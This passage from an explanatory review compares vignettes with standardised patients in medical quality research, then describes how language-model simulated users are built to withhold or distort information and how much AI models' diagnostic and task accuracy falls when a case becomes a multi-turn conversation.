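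The doctors may also have been treating the symptoms first and planning to order tests if they persisted, which would be sensible because most people with a cough don't have tuberculosis. But many did not simply wait. In China, 61% of visits ended with an antibiotic that does not treat tuberculosis. In India, China and Kenya, though not in South Africa, Daniels and colleagues found that providers gave widely varying combinations of drugs, sometimes including steroids, which can hide the disease and delay its diagnosis.

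#### Knowing about the test

Doctors answering a vignette know that it is a test and may try harder. Doctors seeing a standardised patient may do the same if they realise the patient is an actor. Only 4% of the Chinese village and township doctors said they had suspected one. In Delhi, providers detected 4.7% of the standardised patients, according to Grand Challenges Canada, which helped to fund the study. But doctors in the California recordings reported detecting the actor in 27 of the 40 visits. If they then took more care, that would help explain why the results resembled those of the vignettes.

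Detection doesn't explain all of the American results, though. The systematic review *Are there valid proxy measures of clinical behaviour?* (Hrisos, Eccles and colleagues, 2009) gives a detection rate of 3% for the 2000 trial, whose two averages were just as close together as those in 2004. Doctors in both countries had also agreed to the visits in advance, so even those who never noticed an actor may have been more careful than usual.

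The order of the tests probably matters less. Sylvia and colleagues gave doctors the vignette after the actor's visit, so the visit might have served as practice. Meng and colleagues gave it a month before the visit and still found a large gap for diabetes.

#### Equipment and scoring

The American doctors worked in well-equipped medical centres, and many were teaching staff or in training. None of the Chinese village clinics had an X-ray machine, though a doctor can still order an X-ray on a vignette. Township centres with a machine and someone to run it managed 46% of visits correctly, compared with 28% at the others. But 46% is far below 81%, and doctors without a machine could have referred the patient.

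The scoring also makes the gaps look more different than they are. Peabody's team averaged over many small actions (about 21 criteria per case in the 2000 trial), whereas Sylvia and colleagues asked whether the doctor took at least one of three decisive steps. If ordering a chest X-ray were one of 21 equally weighted criteria, and doctors ordered it 47 percentage points less often in the clinic than on the vignette, their average score would fall by only 2.2 points (47 divided by 21) if nothing else changed. A small difference in the American averages could therefore hide a large one in a single important decision. It is less likely to hide a failure throughout the visit, because Peabody's team also compared history-taking, examination, diagnosis and treatment separately and found broadly the same pattern.

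Strict scoring can also create a gap. When doctors in Sichuan saw standardised patients, about 80% said the patient had diabetes, but only about 4% specified type 2. Meng and colleagues counted only "type 2 diabetes" as correct. A doctor may see no reason to tell a patient the type, but include it when an interviewer asks for a diagnosis. The diabetes gap in the table therefore partly reflects how precisely doctors spoke.

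The American and Chinese studies differ in all of these respects, so comparing them does not show how much each difference contributes. A cleaner test would send the same actors to the same doctors and vary only whether the doctors know the patients are actors.

### When the averages agree but the doctors do not

Even if the average scores matched perfectly, vignettes might still measure individual doctors incorrectly. Suppose one doctor scores 80% with actors and 60% on vignettes, while another scores 60% with actors and 80% on vignettes. Both methods give an average of 70%, but they rank the doctors in opposite order. Hrisos and colleagues therefore reject comparing average scores as a way to validate vignettes.

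Their review includes *Simulated patients in general practice* (1987), in which Rethans and van Boven sent simulated patients with a urinary tract infection to Dutch general practitioners and gave the same doctors a written version of the case two months later. The average number of actions was almost identical, with 10.04 performed with the patients and 9.88 listed on paper. But on paper the doctors listed fewer obligatory actions and more superfluous ones, and these differences largely cancelled out in the total.

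Correlations show whether the individual people who do well by one method also do well by the other. Hrisos and colleagues report correlations from 0.26 to 0.68 in a 1980 study of 30 Canadian pharmacists, so vignette scores accounted for 7% to 46% of the variation in scores with simulated patients. Some of the mismatch comes from the tests themselves, since two of the vignettes described a different complication from the one the simulated patient presented. A few cases are also too few to rank people reliably by either method, as the previous section explained. A high correlation would not rule out a know-do gap, because the correlation would be perfect even if every doctor scored exactly 45 points lower in the clinic.

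The 2000 paper recommended using vignettes to measure the quality of care that a group of doctors provides. According to UCSF, Peabody later called them a very precise way to measure an individual doctor's strengths and weaknesses. The close averages support the claim about groups much better than the claim about individuals.

*Does competence of general practitioners predict their performance?* (1991) uses *competence* for what a doctor is capable of and *performance* for what the doctor does in daily practice. Vignettes are better evidence of competence. *Validation of a New Method for Testing Provider Clinical Quality* reaches the same conclusion for poorer countries, although *Large-Scale Evaluation of Quality of Care in 6 Countries* defends vignettes, arguing that they correlate well with actual practice. Standardised patients are better evidence of performance, but they only show how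 a doctor handles a first visit from a stranger. Kwan, Daniels and colleagues (2019), in *Use of standardised patients for healthcare quality research*, add that many real patients describe their symptoms less clearly than standardised patients do.

The two methods are most useful together, because comparing their results can help show whether poor care comes from missing knowledge or from knowledge that doctors don't use, which need different remedies. The Sichuan doctors rarely diagnosed angina under either method, so teaching them to recognise it might help. In the tuberculosis study, 81% of the village and township doctors knew an acceptable next step, and more teaching would do little for those who knew it but didn't take it.

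## How is a simulated user built to withhold or distort information?

Trainers teach standardised patients to hold facts back until they hear the right question, and software designers have to program the same restraint into a simulated user. Early attempts were made for telephone systems that handled tasks such as booking flights. In 1997, Wieland Eckert, Esther Levin and Roberto Pieraccini proposed a statistical user model that picked each type of reply, $u_t$, at random with probability $P(u_t \mid s_t)$. This probability depended only on $s_t$, the type of utterance the system had just made, such as a request for the departure city. The simulated caller had no goal and no memory, so it could ask to leave from Boston and, two questions later, from Denver.

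*Agenda-Based User Simulation for Bootstrapping a POMDP Dialogue System* (Schatzmann, Thomson and colleagues, 2007) describes a simulator that gives the caller a goal made up of constraints (a cheap restaurant in the centre) and requests (its phone number). The simulator turns these into items on a stack, called the agenda, and always takes the top item next. At the start the stack might read, from the top: say "cheap", say "central", ask for the phone number, say goodbye. If the system mishears "central" as "southern", the simulator puts a correction on top, so the caller makes it before anything else. The number of items the simulator takes per turn determines how much the caller volunteers.

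*Statistical User Simulation with a Hidden Agenda*, a follow-up, calls the goal and agenda a compact model of the user's "state of mind". The original model used hand-set parameters, but a dialogue system trained against it still did well with human subjects.

These simulators exchanged coded meanings with the system instead of ordinary sentences. A language model can easily write the sentences, but getting it to withhold information is harder. In tests by Chen and colleagues, a language model playing the user freely could drift from its scenario or disclose facts at the wrong time. In *MEDPI*, Fajardo, Proniakin and colleagues (2026) also criticize simulated patients who cooperate too readily and reveal key information too early. Many recent designs therefore bring back explicit goals, states and rules to constrain the language model.

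### The parts of a language-model simulator

A typical simulator has a case file, a persona, disclosure rules, a conversation loop, a stopping rule and a grader. *AutoMedic* (Oh, Park and Kim, 2025) builds most of these automatically from a multiple-choice exam question, which is a vignette with options attached. A language model first discards unsuitable questions, such as those that test general knowledge or depend on an image that the text does not describe. It then sorts the facts in each remaining question into three groups. The assistant under test receives only the patient's basic details, such as age and sex. The simulated patient also receives the complaint, medical history and habits. A separate "clinical staff" model holds the examination and test results and releases them on request.

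The case file will have gaps, because an assistant can ask about things that the case writer never considered. Designers handle these gaps in different ways. Oh and colleagues fill in missing history with plausible random values that don't change the correct answer, but never invent test results. *PersonaChatBench* (2026) leaves the gaps unfilled, so a simulated patient whose record omits allergies cannot say he has none. Kyung, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *PatientSim*, let the model improvise during the conversation. With the model they chose, about 39% of the patient's statements contained something that was not in the file. Clinicians rated these additions an average of 3.91 out of 4 for plausibility, but a plausible addition can still ruin a test. For example, the man with indigestion could plausibly say that the feeling comes on after big meals, which would point the assistant towards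 antacids.

A simulated user can also be given too much information. Kyung and colleagues include the diagnosis with the symptoms in their instructions to the patient model. *PersonaChatBench* gives the diagnosis only to the graders, unless the source case states that the patient already knows it. This is safer because the patient model can't leak a diagnosis it wasn't given.

The persona sets how the simulated user talks. In *SIM-UT* (2026), the local experts who run three medical triage chatbots checked the personas against samples of real conversations. For a respiratory screening programme in India, some personas write in Hindi, some mix Hindi with English, and some write in Punjabi. Others write Hindi in Roman letters with some Marathi words.

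In the loop, the assistant sends a message, the simulator applies its disclosure rules, and the language model words the reply. AutoMedic's loop ends when the assistant declares itself finished or after 20 turns. The assistant then sees the original question and its options for the first time and answers from what it has learned. The same assistant also answers from the complete vignette, so every case has a matched comparison.

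Oh and colleagues combine the two results in an accuracy score:

$$S_{\text{ACC}} = Acc_{\text{Conv}} \times \frac{Acc_{\text{Conv}}}{Acc_{\text{QA}}}$$

where $Acc_{\text{Conv}}$ is the share of correct answers after conversations and $Acc_{\text{QA}}$ the share on vignettes. The fraction penalises an assistant that does worse in conversation. But suppose two assistants both answer 60% of cases correctly after a conversation, while one answers 80% of the vignettes correctly and the other 60%. The first scores 0.45 and the second 0.60. The more knowledgeable assistant gets the lower score, although patients would be equally well served by either. It is more informative to report the two accuracies separately.

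### When does a fact come out?

*From Dialogue to Diagnostic Hypotheses* (2026), a paper on psychiatric interviews, treats the simulator as part of the measuring instrument, because its replies determine what evidence an interviewer can get and how much effort that takes. The simulator's disclosure rules largely determine both.

The hard part of ordinary information gating is deciding which questions match a fact. *Automatic Interactive Evaluation for Large Language Models with State Aware Patient Simulator* (2024) has the simulator classify each question before replying. An effective question should get a complete answer with nothing extra, and an ineffective one should get no medical facts. If the assistant asks about something absent from the file, the simulated patient should deny it. This rule is risky when the file is incomplete, because the patient then answers "no" about anything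 that was not recorded.

A simulator can also release facts turn by turn. In *MedKGEval*, Yu, Ying and colleagues (2026) use a "director" model that gives the simulated patient one or two symptoms per round. The assistant can also ask about a particular symptom and get details. When the symptoms run out, the patient asks outright for a diagnosis. Much of the evidence therefore arrives whether or not the assistant asks for it, as with the shards of Laban and colleagues. *TeleMedBench* (2026) gives its patients an agenda for the consultation, which includes disclosing facts, asking questions, sharing attachments and correcting themselves.

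A simulated user can also withhold information depending on how the assistant asks. Kyung and colleagues tell a simulated patient with basic English to answer "What?" or "I don't understand" to any question with difficult words, long sentences or complex grammar, and to keep doing so until the question is simple enough. The patient knows the answer throughout, but an assistant that asks about "exertional precipitants" won't learn that climbing stairs brings on the symptoms.

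How clearly a simulated user answers can also depend on trust. A highly confused patient in PatientSim begins with unrelated answers. Asked about shortness of breath, the patient may only repeat that his chest hurts. The confusion fades in stages, every four or five turns, but only if the doctor keeps offering reassurance. Even a reassuring assistant therefore needs about eight to ten turns to get clear answers, which would be up to half of the 20 turns that AutoMedic allows. A turn limit that is ample for cooperative users can thus leave very little time to question a confused one.

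### Six kinds of imperfect disclosure

Users can fail to convey the facts in at least six ways, and they call for different responses from the assistant.

| Kind | The man with indigestion | What may help |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | Does not think to mention the stairs | Asking about them |
| Vagueness | Says the feeling "comes and goes" | Asking about one particular occasion |
| Forgotten history | Does not remember that a doctor once treated him for high blood pressure | Checking his records, or allowing for the gap |
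| False belief | Blames spicy food | Asking what happened instead of what caused it |
| Contradiction | Says the feeling lasts minutes, then that it lasted all night | Pointing out the conflict |
| Deliberate concealment | Smokes, but says he gave up years ago | Explaining why the answer matters |

Asking more questions can draw out details that a simulated user has omitted, but not details the user is meant to have forgotten. A tester who labels all six as "a difficult patient" can't tell which skill an assistant lacks.

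PatientSim covers several of these kinds. Its 170 case files come from a Boston hospital's emergency department records, and each has 24 items, such as medications, pain level and symptoms the patient denies. The persona combines one of six personalities (neutral, distrustful, impatient, overanxious, overly positive or verbose) with one of three levels of English and either high or low recall. This gives 36 personas, and a highly confused patient with otherwise ordinary settings is the 37th.

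Low recall in PatientSim mainly affects medical history. The patient is instructed to forget diagnoses, operations, family history, current medication and even medical devices in use, but not present symptoms, so a man with low recall could still describe the stairs perfectly. The overly positive patient is more dangerous in the indigestion case, because he is instructed to play down serious symptoms as mild or temporary and to show no distress.

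Kyung and colleagues excluded records that mentioned coma, stupor or an altered mental state, then used the prompt to make the simulated patients in some of the remaining cases confused. An emergency doctor with 13 years' experience approved the design, but the confusion does not come from the patient records.

*Think Like a Doctor* (2026) found that PatientSim's patients often gave enough detail for a diagnosis, and made them vaguer about where a symptom is, what it feels like, how long it has lasted, how it began, and what makes it better or worse. In that version, good recall applies only to past illnesses. Articulate patients may offer their own diagnosis instead of describing their symptoms, and talkative ones may obscure the missing details with irrelevant text. For the man with indigestion, the most important of these details is what makes the symptom better or worse, because his whole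 case depends on what brings the feeling on.

*GPAgentBench-2K* (2026) has one setting for "anamnestic fidelity", meaning how faithfully a patient recounts their medical history, and another for disorientation. At low fidelity, patients give vague or incomplete answers. Because one setting controls both, an assistant's low score would not show whether vagueness or omission caused it to fail.

#### Uncooperative users

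Deliberate concealment is harder to simulate. In PatientSim, the distrustful patient questions the doctor's motives, refuses to answer questions that seem unnecessary and cites friends or websites against the doctor's advice. This patient resists openly, so an assistant can see that something is missing. The instructions don't tell the patient to lie, so they don't produce, for example, a smoker who falsely says he has quit.

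Most of the eight models that Kyung and colleagues tested were also poor at playing impatient and distrustful patients. The researchers suspect that this is because safety training discourages hostile replies. If so, a tester could select a distrustful persona and still get a fairly cooperative patient.

*MoBayes* (2026) uses PatientSim's scheme for five patient personas: plain, overanxious (reports too much), distrustful (withholds information), dazed (recalls poorly) and verbose (wanders off the subject). Its main experiments use only the plain, cooperative patient, so their results come from the easiest kind of user. The other four personas appear only in a supplementary test.

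A simulated user may contradict the case file by design, but a language model also does this by accident. Among statements that related to the case file, Kyung and colleagues found that 1.9% contradicted it with their chosen model and 6.1% with the worst of the eight models. An assistant that notices the conflict and asks about it is behaving well in either case. But if the tester didn't plan the contradiction, the grader may not know which version to treat as true. A simulator that distorts facts on purpose should record every distortion, so that graders don't mistake the software's errors for the patient's intended behavior.

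### The indigestion case with disclosure rules

To make a simulated user of the man with indigestion, a designer could attach a rule to each fact.

| Fact in the case file | When the man reveals it |
|---|---|
| He has had "indigestion" for three weeks | In his opening message |
| He has no pain now | In his second message, whatever the assistant asks |
| The feeling is tight and burning, behind the breastbone | If asked what it feels like or where it is |
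| Antacids have made little difference | If asked what he has tried |
| Climbing the stairs brings it on | If asked what brings it on, or what he was doing at the time |
| It passes within minutes of sitting down | If asked how long it lasts or what relieves it |
| He smokes | If asked, once the assistant has explained why it matters |

The second row releases a fact by turn and the last depends on trust. The others in between depend on a matching question.

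Suppose the assistant replies to the opening message by asking whether anything brings the feeling on. Under full disclosure, the man mentions the stairs, and the assistant needs only one more question, about rest, to give the correct advice.

Under partial disclosure, he answers the same question with "Not really, it just comes and goes." An assistant that accepts this may well suggest a stronger tablet. If the assistant instead asks what he was doing the last time it happened, he says he had just carried the shopping up to his flat. The question about rest, its third, then settles the matter.

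Mistaken disclosure requires adding to the case file that the man blames spicy food. When the assistant asks what brings the feeling on, he says, "Curry. I had one the night before it started." If it asks what he was doing the last time, he mentions the shopping and the stairs, and adds that he had also eaten chilli that weekend. The assistant again needs three questions, but this version is harder because the curry sounds like a complete explanation, whereas a vague answer at least shows that a detail is missing. The assistant also has to tell him that his theory doesn't fit the pattern.

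The correct advice is the same in all three versions because the man's condition has not changed. The case file must therefore store what is true separately from what he believes. If the file mentioned only the curry, it would describe a different patient, for whom antacids might be reasonable advice.

A designer can also make the rules too strict. If no question could reveal the detail about the stairs, the assistant could not get enough facts to determine the correct answer, and the case would fail the sufficiency test that Huang and colleagues proposed. The grader could still reward an assistant that recognised the gap and advised caution, since chest discomfort in a 58-year-old smoker is worrying anyway. But it would be unfair to mark the assistant down for missing a fact that no question could uncover. Before using a case, a designer can check for this problem by asking every permitted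 question and seeing whether the replies are enough to determine the correct answer.

### Simulators with a changing inner state

In the indigestion case, fixed rules determine what the simulated user reveals. Some recent simulators instead update a hidden state after each message, and that state influences the reply.

The patients of Fajardo and colleagues have memories. Each one starts from a "patient packet", a synthetic health record with diagnoses, medication, test results and dated events. The simulator turns the events into memories and gives each an importance score, timestamps, a numerical summary of its meaning and a list of 27 numbers for emotions such as fear, relief and nostalgia. After every message from the assistant, a separate model re-estimates the patient's current emotions. The simulator then retrieves memories that suit the moment in meaning, age, importance and emotion.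 It compares emotions by Tanimoto similarity, which for two lists of scores $a$ and $b$ is

$$T(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert^2 + \lVert b \rVert^2 - a \cdot b}$$

This equals 1 when the lists are identical and 0 when they have no emotion in common. A frightened patient is therefore more likely to recall frightening events. The simulator also tracks what the patient has already disclosed, and uses the patient's emotional state to select what to say and what to withhold.

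Fajardo and colleagues ran 7,097 conversations of up to 50 messages each between 366 such patients and nine language models. One model then writes an imaginary panel discussion of each conversation, and another uses the discussion to score the conversation from 1 to 4 on up to 105 dimensions. The memory system makes withholding hard to trace. If a patient never mentions a medicine, the assistant may have failed to ask, the simulator may not have retrieved the memory, or the patient may have withheld it because of its mood.

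In TurnFlow, Chen and colleagues instead kept the decisions inspectable. Each scenario has a hidden store of facts and a sequence of aims that control when new facts and constraints appear, much like the old agenda. A language model reads the assistant's last message and notes what the assistant asked, got wrong and left unresolved. Fixed rules then determine the user's next move, such as correcting the assistant, supplying a fact or adding a constraint, and a language model puts that move into words. An aim can also require the user to resist a suggestion, express uncertainty or withhold a pivotal fact.

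This arrangement keeps the test comparable between assistants. Two assistants may fail to ask about a budget in different styles, but the simulated user makes the same move if both failures have the same effect on the current aim. The designers also reject scenarios whose opening or early aims give away the final challenge. In an audit of 100 scenarios, reviewers judged the constraints and disclosures plausible in 90. However, real users don't follow a fixed table of moves, and two people can react very differently to the same mistake.

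*KNOWSIM* (Lee, Jin and colleagues, 2026) simulates users who learn during the conversation. It represents a topic as a graph of concepts, with arrows from each concept to those that depend on it. For each concept, the user is unaware of it (0), struggling with it (1), partly familiar with it (2) or very familiar with it (3). Users cannot bring up concepts they are unaware of, and they make realistic mistakes about concepts they are struggling with. Users who know the surrounding concepts ask precise questions, while the others ask vague ones or defer to the assistant. The vagueness comes from gaps in the user's knowledge, which the assistant can fill by explaining things well.

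A good explanation moves a concept up one level, but merely naming it only makes an unaware user aware. Progress stops if the user lacks the prerequisites and slows if the message contains too much at once. The total gain is

$$KG = \sum_{v} \max\bigl(0,\; s_T(v) - s_0(v)\bigr)$$

where $s_0(v)$ and $s_T(v)$ are the user's levels for concept $v$ at the start and end. If three concepts go from 0, 1 and 2 to 1, 3 and 2, the gain is 1 + 2 + 0 = 3. The conversation ends when the user has mastered the target concepts, when progress has stalled over a five-turn window, or after 15 turns. Levels never fall, and none of them stands for a new misconception. KnowSim can therefore show an assistant failing to teach somebody, but not an assistant convincing somebody of a falsehood.

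### Learning from real conversations

All of these simulators follow a designer's idea of how people behave. Another approach is to train a language model on the user's side of real chat logs to predict what a person would write next. Such a model writes more like a person but is hard to steer towards a particular task. UserLM, a model of this type, addresses this by also conditioning on a summary of what the user wants. It learns $P(u_{t+1} \mid I, c_t)$, where $I$ is that summary, $c_t$ is the conversation so far and $u_{t+1}$ is the user's next message.

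In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026) give their simulator what they call latent evaluation states. Before each reply, the simulator writes a private assessment of the assistant's last message, with a thought, a rating from 1 to 5, a judgement of whether the assistant followed the instructions, a reaction (critique, praise or neutral) and a few words of feedback. In one example, a simulated user who wants help with a browser extension privately notes that the assistant has misunderstood the setup, but writes only "try something different", so the assistant isn't told what went wrong.

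The simulator was trained on about 130,000 English conversations between people and ChatGPT. The training data also includes the users' private thoughts, which another language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, inferred from the transcripts. The simulator therefore learns that model's guesses about why people wrote what they did. It also works from a general intent instead of a case file, so if it never mentions a fact, a tester can't tell whether it withheld the fact or never had it.

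Matos, Buege and colleagues (2026), in *The complexities of patient-centred conversational artificial intelligence*, describe a simulator that combines real conversations with controlled medical content. They analysed 2,053 conversations between patients and a health chatbot and found that people varied widely in how they communicated and expressed emotion. The simulator has separate components for clinical content, emotional state, conversational strategy and communication style. Two of the researchers had also worked on an earlier simulator, described in *AI Agents for Conversational Patient Triage* (Rashidian, Li and colleagues, 2025), that drew its cases from real patient encounters in health records.

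Keeping the components separate makes results easier to interpret because a tester can change the patient's tone without also changing how much he discloses. PatientSim's overly positive personality changes the patient's tone and also leads him to underreport symptoms, so a wrong answer could come from either. Matos and colleagues tested how well four language models judged urgency, using five personas and 1,164 cases graded by clinicians. They found that communication style could significantly change the triage result.

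Human graders could tell the simulated conversations from real ones only 55% of the time, barely better than guessing. But even realistic simulated users may not leave out the same things real people do. Matos and colleagues note that embarrassment may lead a patient to omit a relevant symptom unless the chatbot asks about it sensitively. A transcript of that conversation would not mention the symptom, so researchers who want to learn what people leave out also need another source, such as a medical record or a later interview with the same person.

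## How far do scores fall when the same case becomes a conversation?

Language models usually diagnose fewer cases correctly when they have to question a simulated patient than when they read the same case in full. In matched comparisons, accuracy falls by anywhere from under 10 to nearly 50 percentage points, partly because some facts never come up and partly because others emerge in pieces over many messages. An experiment on models from 2023 can be used to estimate how much each matters.

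### Four versions of each case

In *An evaluation framework for clinical use of large language models*, Johri, Jeong and colleagues (2025) built a test called CRAFT-MD from 2,000 vignettes, most of them practice questions for the US medical licensing exam. They ran every case in four formats, with four answer options and again without them. The table gives the share of correct diagnoses for the November 2023 version of GPT-4.

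| Format | What the model works from | Four options | Free response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vignette | The complete written case | 0.820 | 0.486 |
| Summarised conversation | One paragraph containing what the patient said in the full conversation | 0.669 | 0.272 |
| Multi-turn conversation | The patient's answers to its own questions | 0.627 | 0.264 |
| Single-turn conversation | The patient's opening description only | 0.520 | 0.133 |

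In the multi-turn conversation, the simulated patient used the vignette to answer each question in one sentence of everyday language. The model kept asking questions until it gave a final diagnosis. For the summarised version, GPT-3.5 rewrote the patient's replies as a short case description.

With four options, GPT-4 lost 0.193 between the vignette and the multi-turn conversation. The summary splits that loss in two:

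$$\underbrace{0.820 - 0.669}_{0.151} + \underbrace{0.669 - 0.627}_{0.042} = 0.193$$

The summary is as well organized as a vignette but contains only what the patient revealed, so the 0.151 difference between vignette and summary can be attributed to facts missing from the summary. The summary and the conversation should contain the same facts, so the 0.042 difference between them can be attributed to those facts being scattered over many turns. By this estimate, missing facts account for 78% of the total loss.

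The bottom row shows that if GPT-4 had asked no questions, its score would have fallen by 0.300 instead of 0.193, so its questions recovered only a little over a third of the loss caused by details missing from the patient's opening description.

In free response, the total loss is 0.222, of which 0.214 is associated with missing facts and 0.008 with scattering. The 0.008 is not statistically significant. Asking questions again recovered a little over a third of the loss (0.131 of 0.353).

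With four options, GPT-3.5 lost almost exactly as much as GPT-4, and the loss was split in almost the same proportions. The much smaller Mistral-7B lost 0.211, including 0.087 associated with scattering, and did slightly better when it asked no questions. LLaMA-2-7B had the smallest loss, 0.076, but this was over half of its margin above chance, since it started at 0.395 and blind guessing would score 0.25. GPT-4 lost about a third of its margin.

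### What the split takes for granted

The calculation assumes that the summary and the conversation differ only in layout. But GPT-3.5 wrote the summary from the patient's replies without the questions, so a bare "no" would have lost its meaning. If that happened often, the summaries contained less information than the conversations, and spreading the information across a conversation lowered scores by more than 0.042.

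The vignette and the summary also differ in vocabulary. Dermatologists who reviewed a sample of the skin cases found medical terms in every vignette but in only 7% of the conversations. A "vesicular rash" in one vignette became "blisters" when the patient described it. Some of the 0.151 drop may therefore come from losing precise terms rather than facts.

The scoring method has a smaller effect. After some multi-turn conversations, a model declined to pick any of the four options because it had too little information. Johri and colleagues marked these refusals wrong, though a random guess would have been right a quarter of the time.

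The split also measures the effect of scattering only on the facts that GPT-4 collected. In free response, those facts were enough for a correct diagnosis in barely a quarter of cases, whatever the layout. The figure of 0.008 therefore doesn't show that GPT-4 would cope well with a complete set of facts spread over 20 messages.

The most serious problem is that the design made some facts hard for the model to get. Some vignettes included examination findings and laboratory results, which patients often don't know. The model's instructions were to ask about symptoms, medical history, medication and family history, but did not mention examinations or tests.

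*A Multi-AI Agent Framework for Interactive Neurosurgical Education and Evaluation* shows how much access to examination and test results can affect scores. The study tested GPT-4o on 218 text-only questions, 73% of which contained objective findings. In free response, GPT-4o diagnosed 78.4% of cases correctly from the vignettes, but only 30.3% when it could talk only to a simulated patient. When it could also request examination and test results from a second model, its accuracy rose to 61.8%, recovering about two thirds of the loss (31.5 of 48.1 points). The recovery was much smaller with answer options, where accuracy was 89.0% on the vignettes, 60.9% with the patient alone, and 67.4% with the second model added.

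The researchers rewrote the instructions for the doctor and patient models at the same time, so access to results may not explain the whole recovery. Still, much of the loss in the patient-only version came from how they had built the test. The remaining loss is harder to attribute to the format, because ten neurosurgery residents scored 70% in free-response conversations on a small set of questions, while GPT-4o scored 28%.

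### Losing the options as well

Several of the same researchers ran a broader comparison on puzzles from the medical journal *JAMA*. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Diagnostic Performance on JAMA Clinical Challenges*, Sangwon, Zhang and colleagues (2025) turned 815 cases into conversations. One model played the patient, and another supplied examination findings, laboratory results and images when the assistant under test asked for them.

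| Model | Vignette, with options | Conversation, with options | Conversation, free response |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 79.8% | 69.1% | 31.7% |
| GPT-4o | 74.5% | 51.3% | 20.7% |
| LLaMA-3-70B | 70.9% | 49.7% | 22.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled, 70B) | 69.0% | 34.0% | 9.3% |

In the table, o1's score falls by 48 points in total, of which 37.4 come from removing the answer options and only 10.7 from the switch to conversation. The distilled DeepSeek model shows the reverse pattern, losing 35.0 points to the conversation and 24.7 to the missing options.

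Both o1 and the DeepSeek model are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. One model's score fell the least in conversation and the other's fell the most, so reasoning did not by itself prevent a drop in score.

Multiple-choice options may help models more than they help specialists. In CRAFT-MD, removing the options lowered GPT-4's accuracy by 33.4 percentage points on vignettes and 36.3 points in conversations. Dermatologists who answered the skin vignettes scored 86% with options and 87% without.

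### When the user reveals everything anyway

In the medical tests, an assistant that asks poor questions gets too few facts. Laban and colleagues ruled this out by having their simulated user volunteer every piece of the task unless the assistant solves it sooner. Any drop in score must therefore come from how the information arrives and what the model does before it has all of it.

The experiment covered 15 models and 600 instructions from six kinds of task. Each instruction was cut into pieces and run ten times in each format. On average, performance in conversation was 39% lower than on the original instruction. When the models received all the pieces at once as a list, they kept 95.1% of their original performance, so the rewording explains little of the fall. The results for GPT-4.1, one of the strongest models tested, are typical.

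| Task | Original instruction | All pieces in a list | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python functions | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 |
| Database queries | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 |
| Calls to software tools | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 |
| Captions for tables | 54.6 | 54.4 | 28.6 |
| School arithmetic | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 |
| Summaries of documents | 26.5 | 26.8 | 13.3 |

The 39% fall is relative, not in percentage points. GPT-4.1's average over the six tasks fell 27 points, from 76.2 to 49.0. The medical studies mostly report points, so their figures are not directly comparable with the 39%.

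Laban and colleagues cut 31 instructions into two to eight pieces and tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on them. Both models did much worse with two pieces than with the whole instruction, and cutting more finely made little further difference.

Translation was an exception. Neither model's English translation got worse when the user supplied a German document two sentences at a time. A translator can finish each sentence as it comes, but a new condition in a programming task may change the whole function.

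#### Lower ability or lower consistency?

Because they ran every instruction ten times, Laban and colleagues could ask whether models had become less able or merely less consistent. They defined *aptitude* as the 90th percentile of a model's scores on an instruction, and *unreliability* as the distance between the 90th and the 10th percentile:

$$A = P_{90}(S), \qquad U = P_{90}(S) - P_{10}(S)$$

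"LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation" found that when the original instruction became a conversation, models' aptitude fell by 16% on average and their unreliability rose by 112%. In conversation, a model's good and bad runs on the same instruction scored about 50 points apart. The paper concludes that models mostly lose reliability and keep most of their ability.

That conclusion depends heavily on how aptitude and unreliability are defined. Four of the six tasks have only two possible scores, 0 for a wrong answer and 100 for a right one. If a model solves the snowball problem in eight runs out of ten, its 90th percentile is 100 and its 10th is 0, so it has perfect aptitude and the worst possible unreliability. Both percentiles are the same if it solves the problem in only two runs out of ten, so a fall in the success rate from 80% to 20% would not count as a loss of aptitude. The result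 shows that the models could often still solve a task in conversation on a lucky run, but not that their chance of doing so had barely changed.

Turning down the randomness in the models' output does not remove the inconsistency. At the lowest setting, GPT-4o's unreliability was 2.8 on complete instructions and about 30 in conversation. A tiny difference in an early reply can change the rest of the conversation.

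#### Why scattering cost so much more here

Scattering the information across messages accounted for 0.042 of GPT-4's loss in CRAFT-MD but for most of a 39% fall in Laban and colleagues' tasks. A likely reason for the difference is what the models wrote between the user's messages. CRAFT-MD told the model to ask one short question at a time, so the transcript contained few answers that could mislead it later. Laban and colleagues gave no such instruction and did not tell the models that more information was coming. Their models often attempted a full solution early, filled the gaps with assumptions, and then built on the faulty attempt.

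Two experiments test this explanation. In the first, the user restated every piece in a final message. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 90.9 when it saw the list alone, 59.1 in the ordinary conversation, and 76.6 in the conversation with the restatement. The restatement gave it every fact in one place, as the list did, but it still scored 14 points lower than with the list, so the earlier conversation itself hurt its performance.

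In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) took nearly 3,000 finished conversations on the same six kinds of task, replaced each of the model's replies except the last with the word "Acknowledged", and had the model write its final answer again. Scores rose by only 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1. The average loss across their five models was about 0.19, so the models' own earlier replies explain perhaps a seventh of it.

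The average obscures differences between conversations, because an earlier reply can contain useful work as well as mistakes. Li and colleagues also picked 237 conversations in which the model had done clearly worse than on the complete instruction, and replaced one reply at a time. In 63.7% of them, at least one replacement improved the result. Some of those results would have improved if the conversation had simply been rerun, but in a check on one model, replacing a reply helped more than rerunning did. Bad early replies evidently harm some conversations, but most of the average loss remains after they are removed.

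### Has the drop shrunk?

On general tasks, newer models lose somewhat less accuracy when the same case becomes a conversation. Laban's team repeated their experiment with models from GPT-5 onward, and The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* (2026) reports that the average fall went from 39% to 33%. Python tasks improved most, with some models losing only 10% to 20%.

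Li and colleagues ran an older model alongside newer ones, which makes for a fairer comparison.

| Model | Loss from complete instruction to conversation |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 13.7 points |
| Grok 4.5 | 16.4 points |
| GPT-4o | 19.3 points |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21.1 points |
| Qwen3-14B | 22.4 points |

GPT-5.6 Luna lost 13.7 points, about 30% less than GPT-4o, which is two years older. GPT-4o lost more in the original experiment, where its average over the six tasks fell by 28 points, about twice Luna's loss. That figure is not directly comparable with Luna's because Li and colleagues used the lowest randomness setting, capped the length of replies and scored only the final answer, any of which could have changed the size of the gap.

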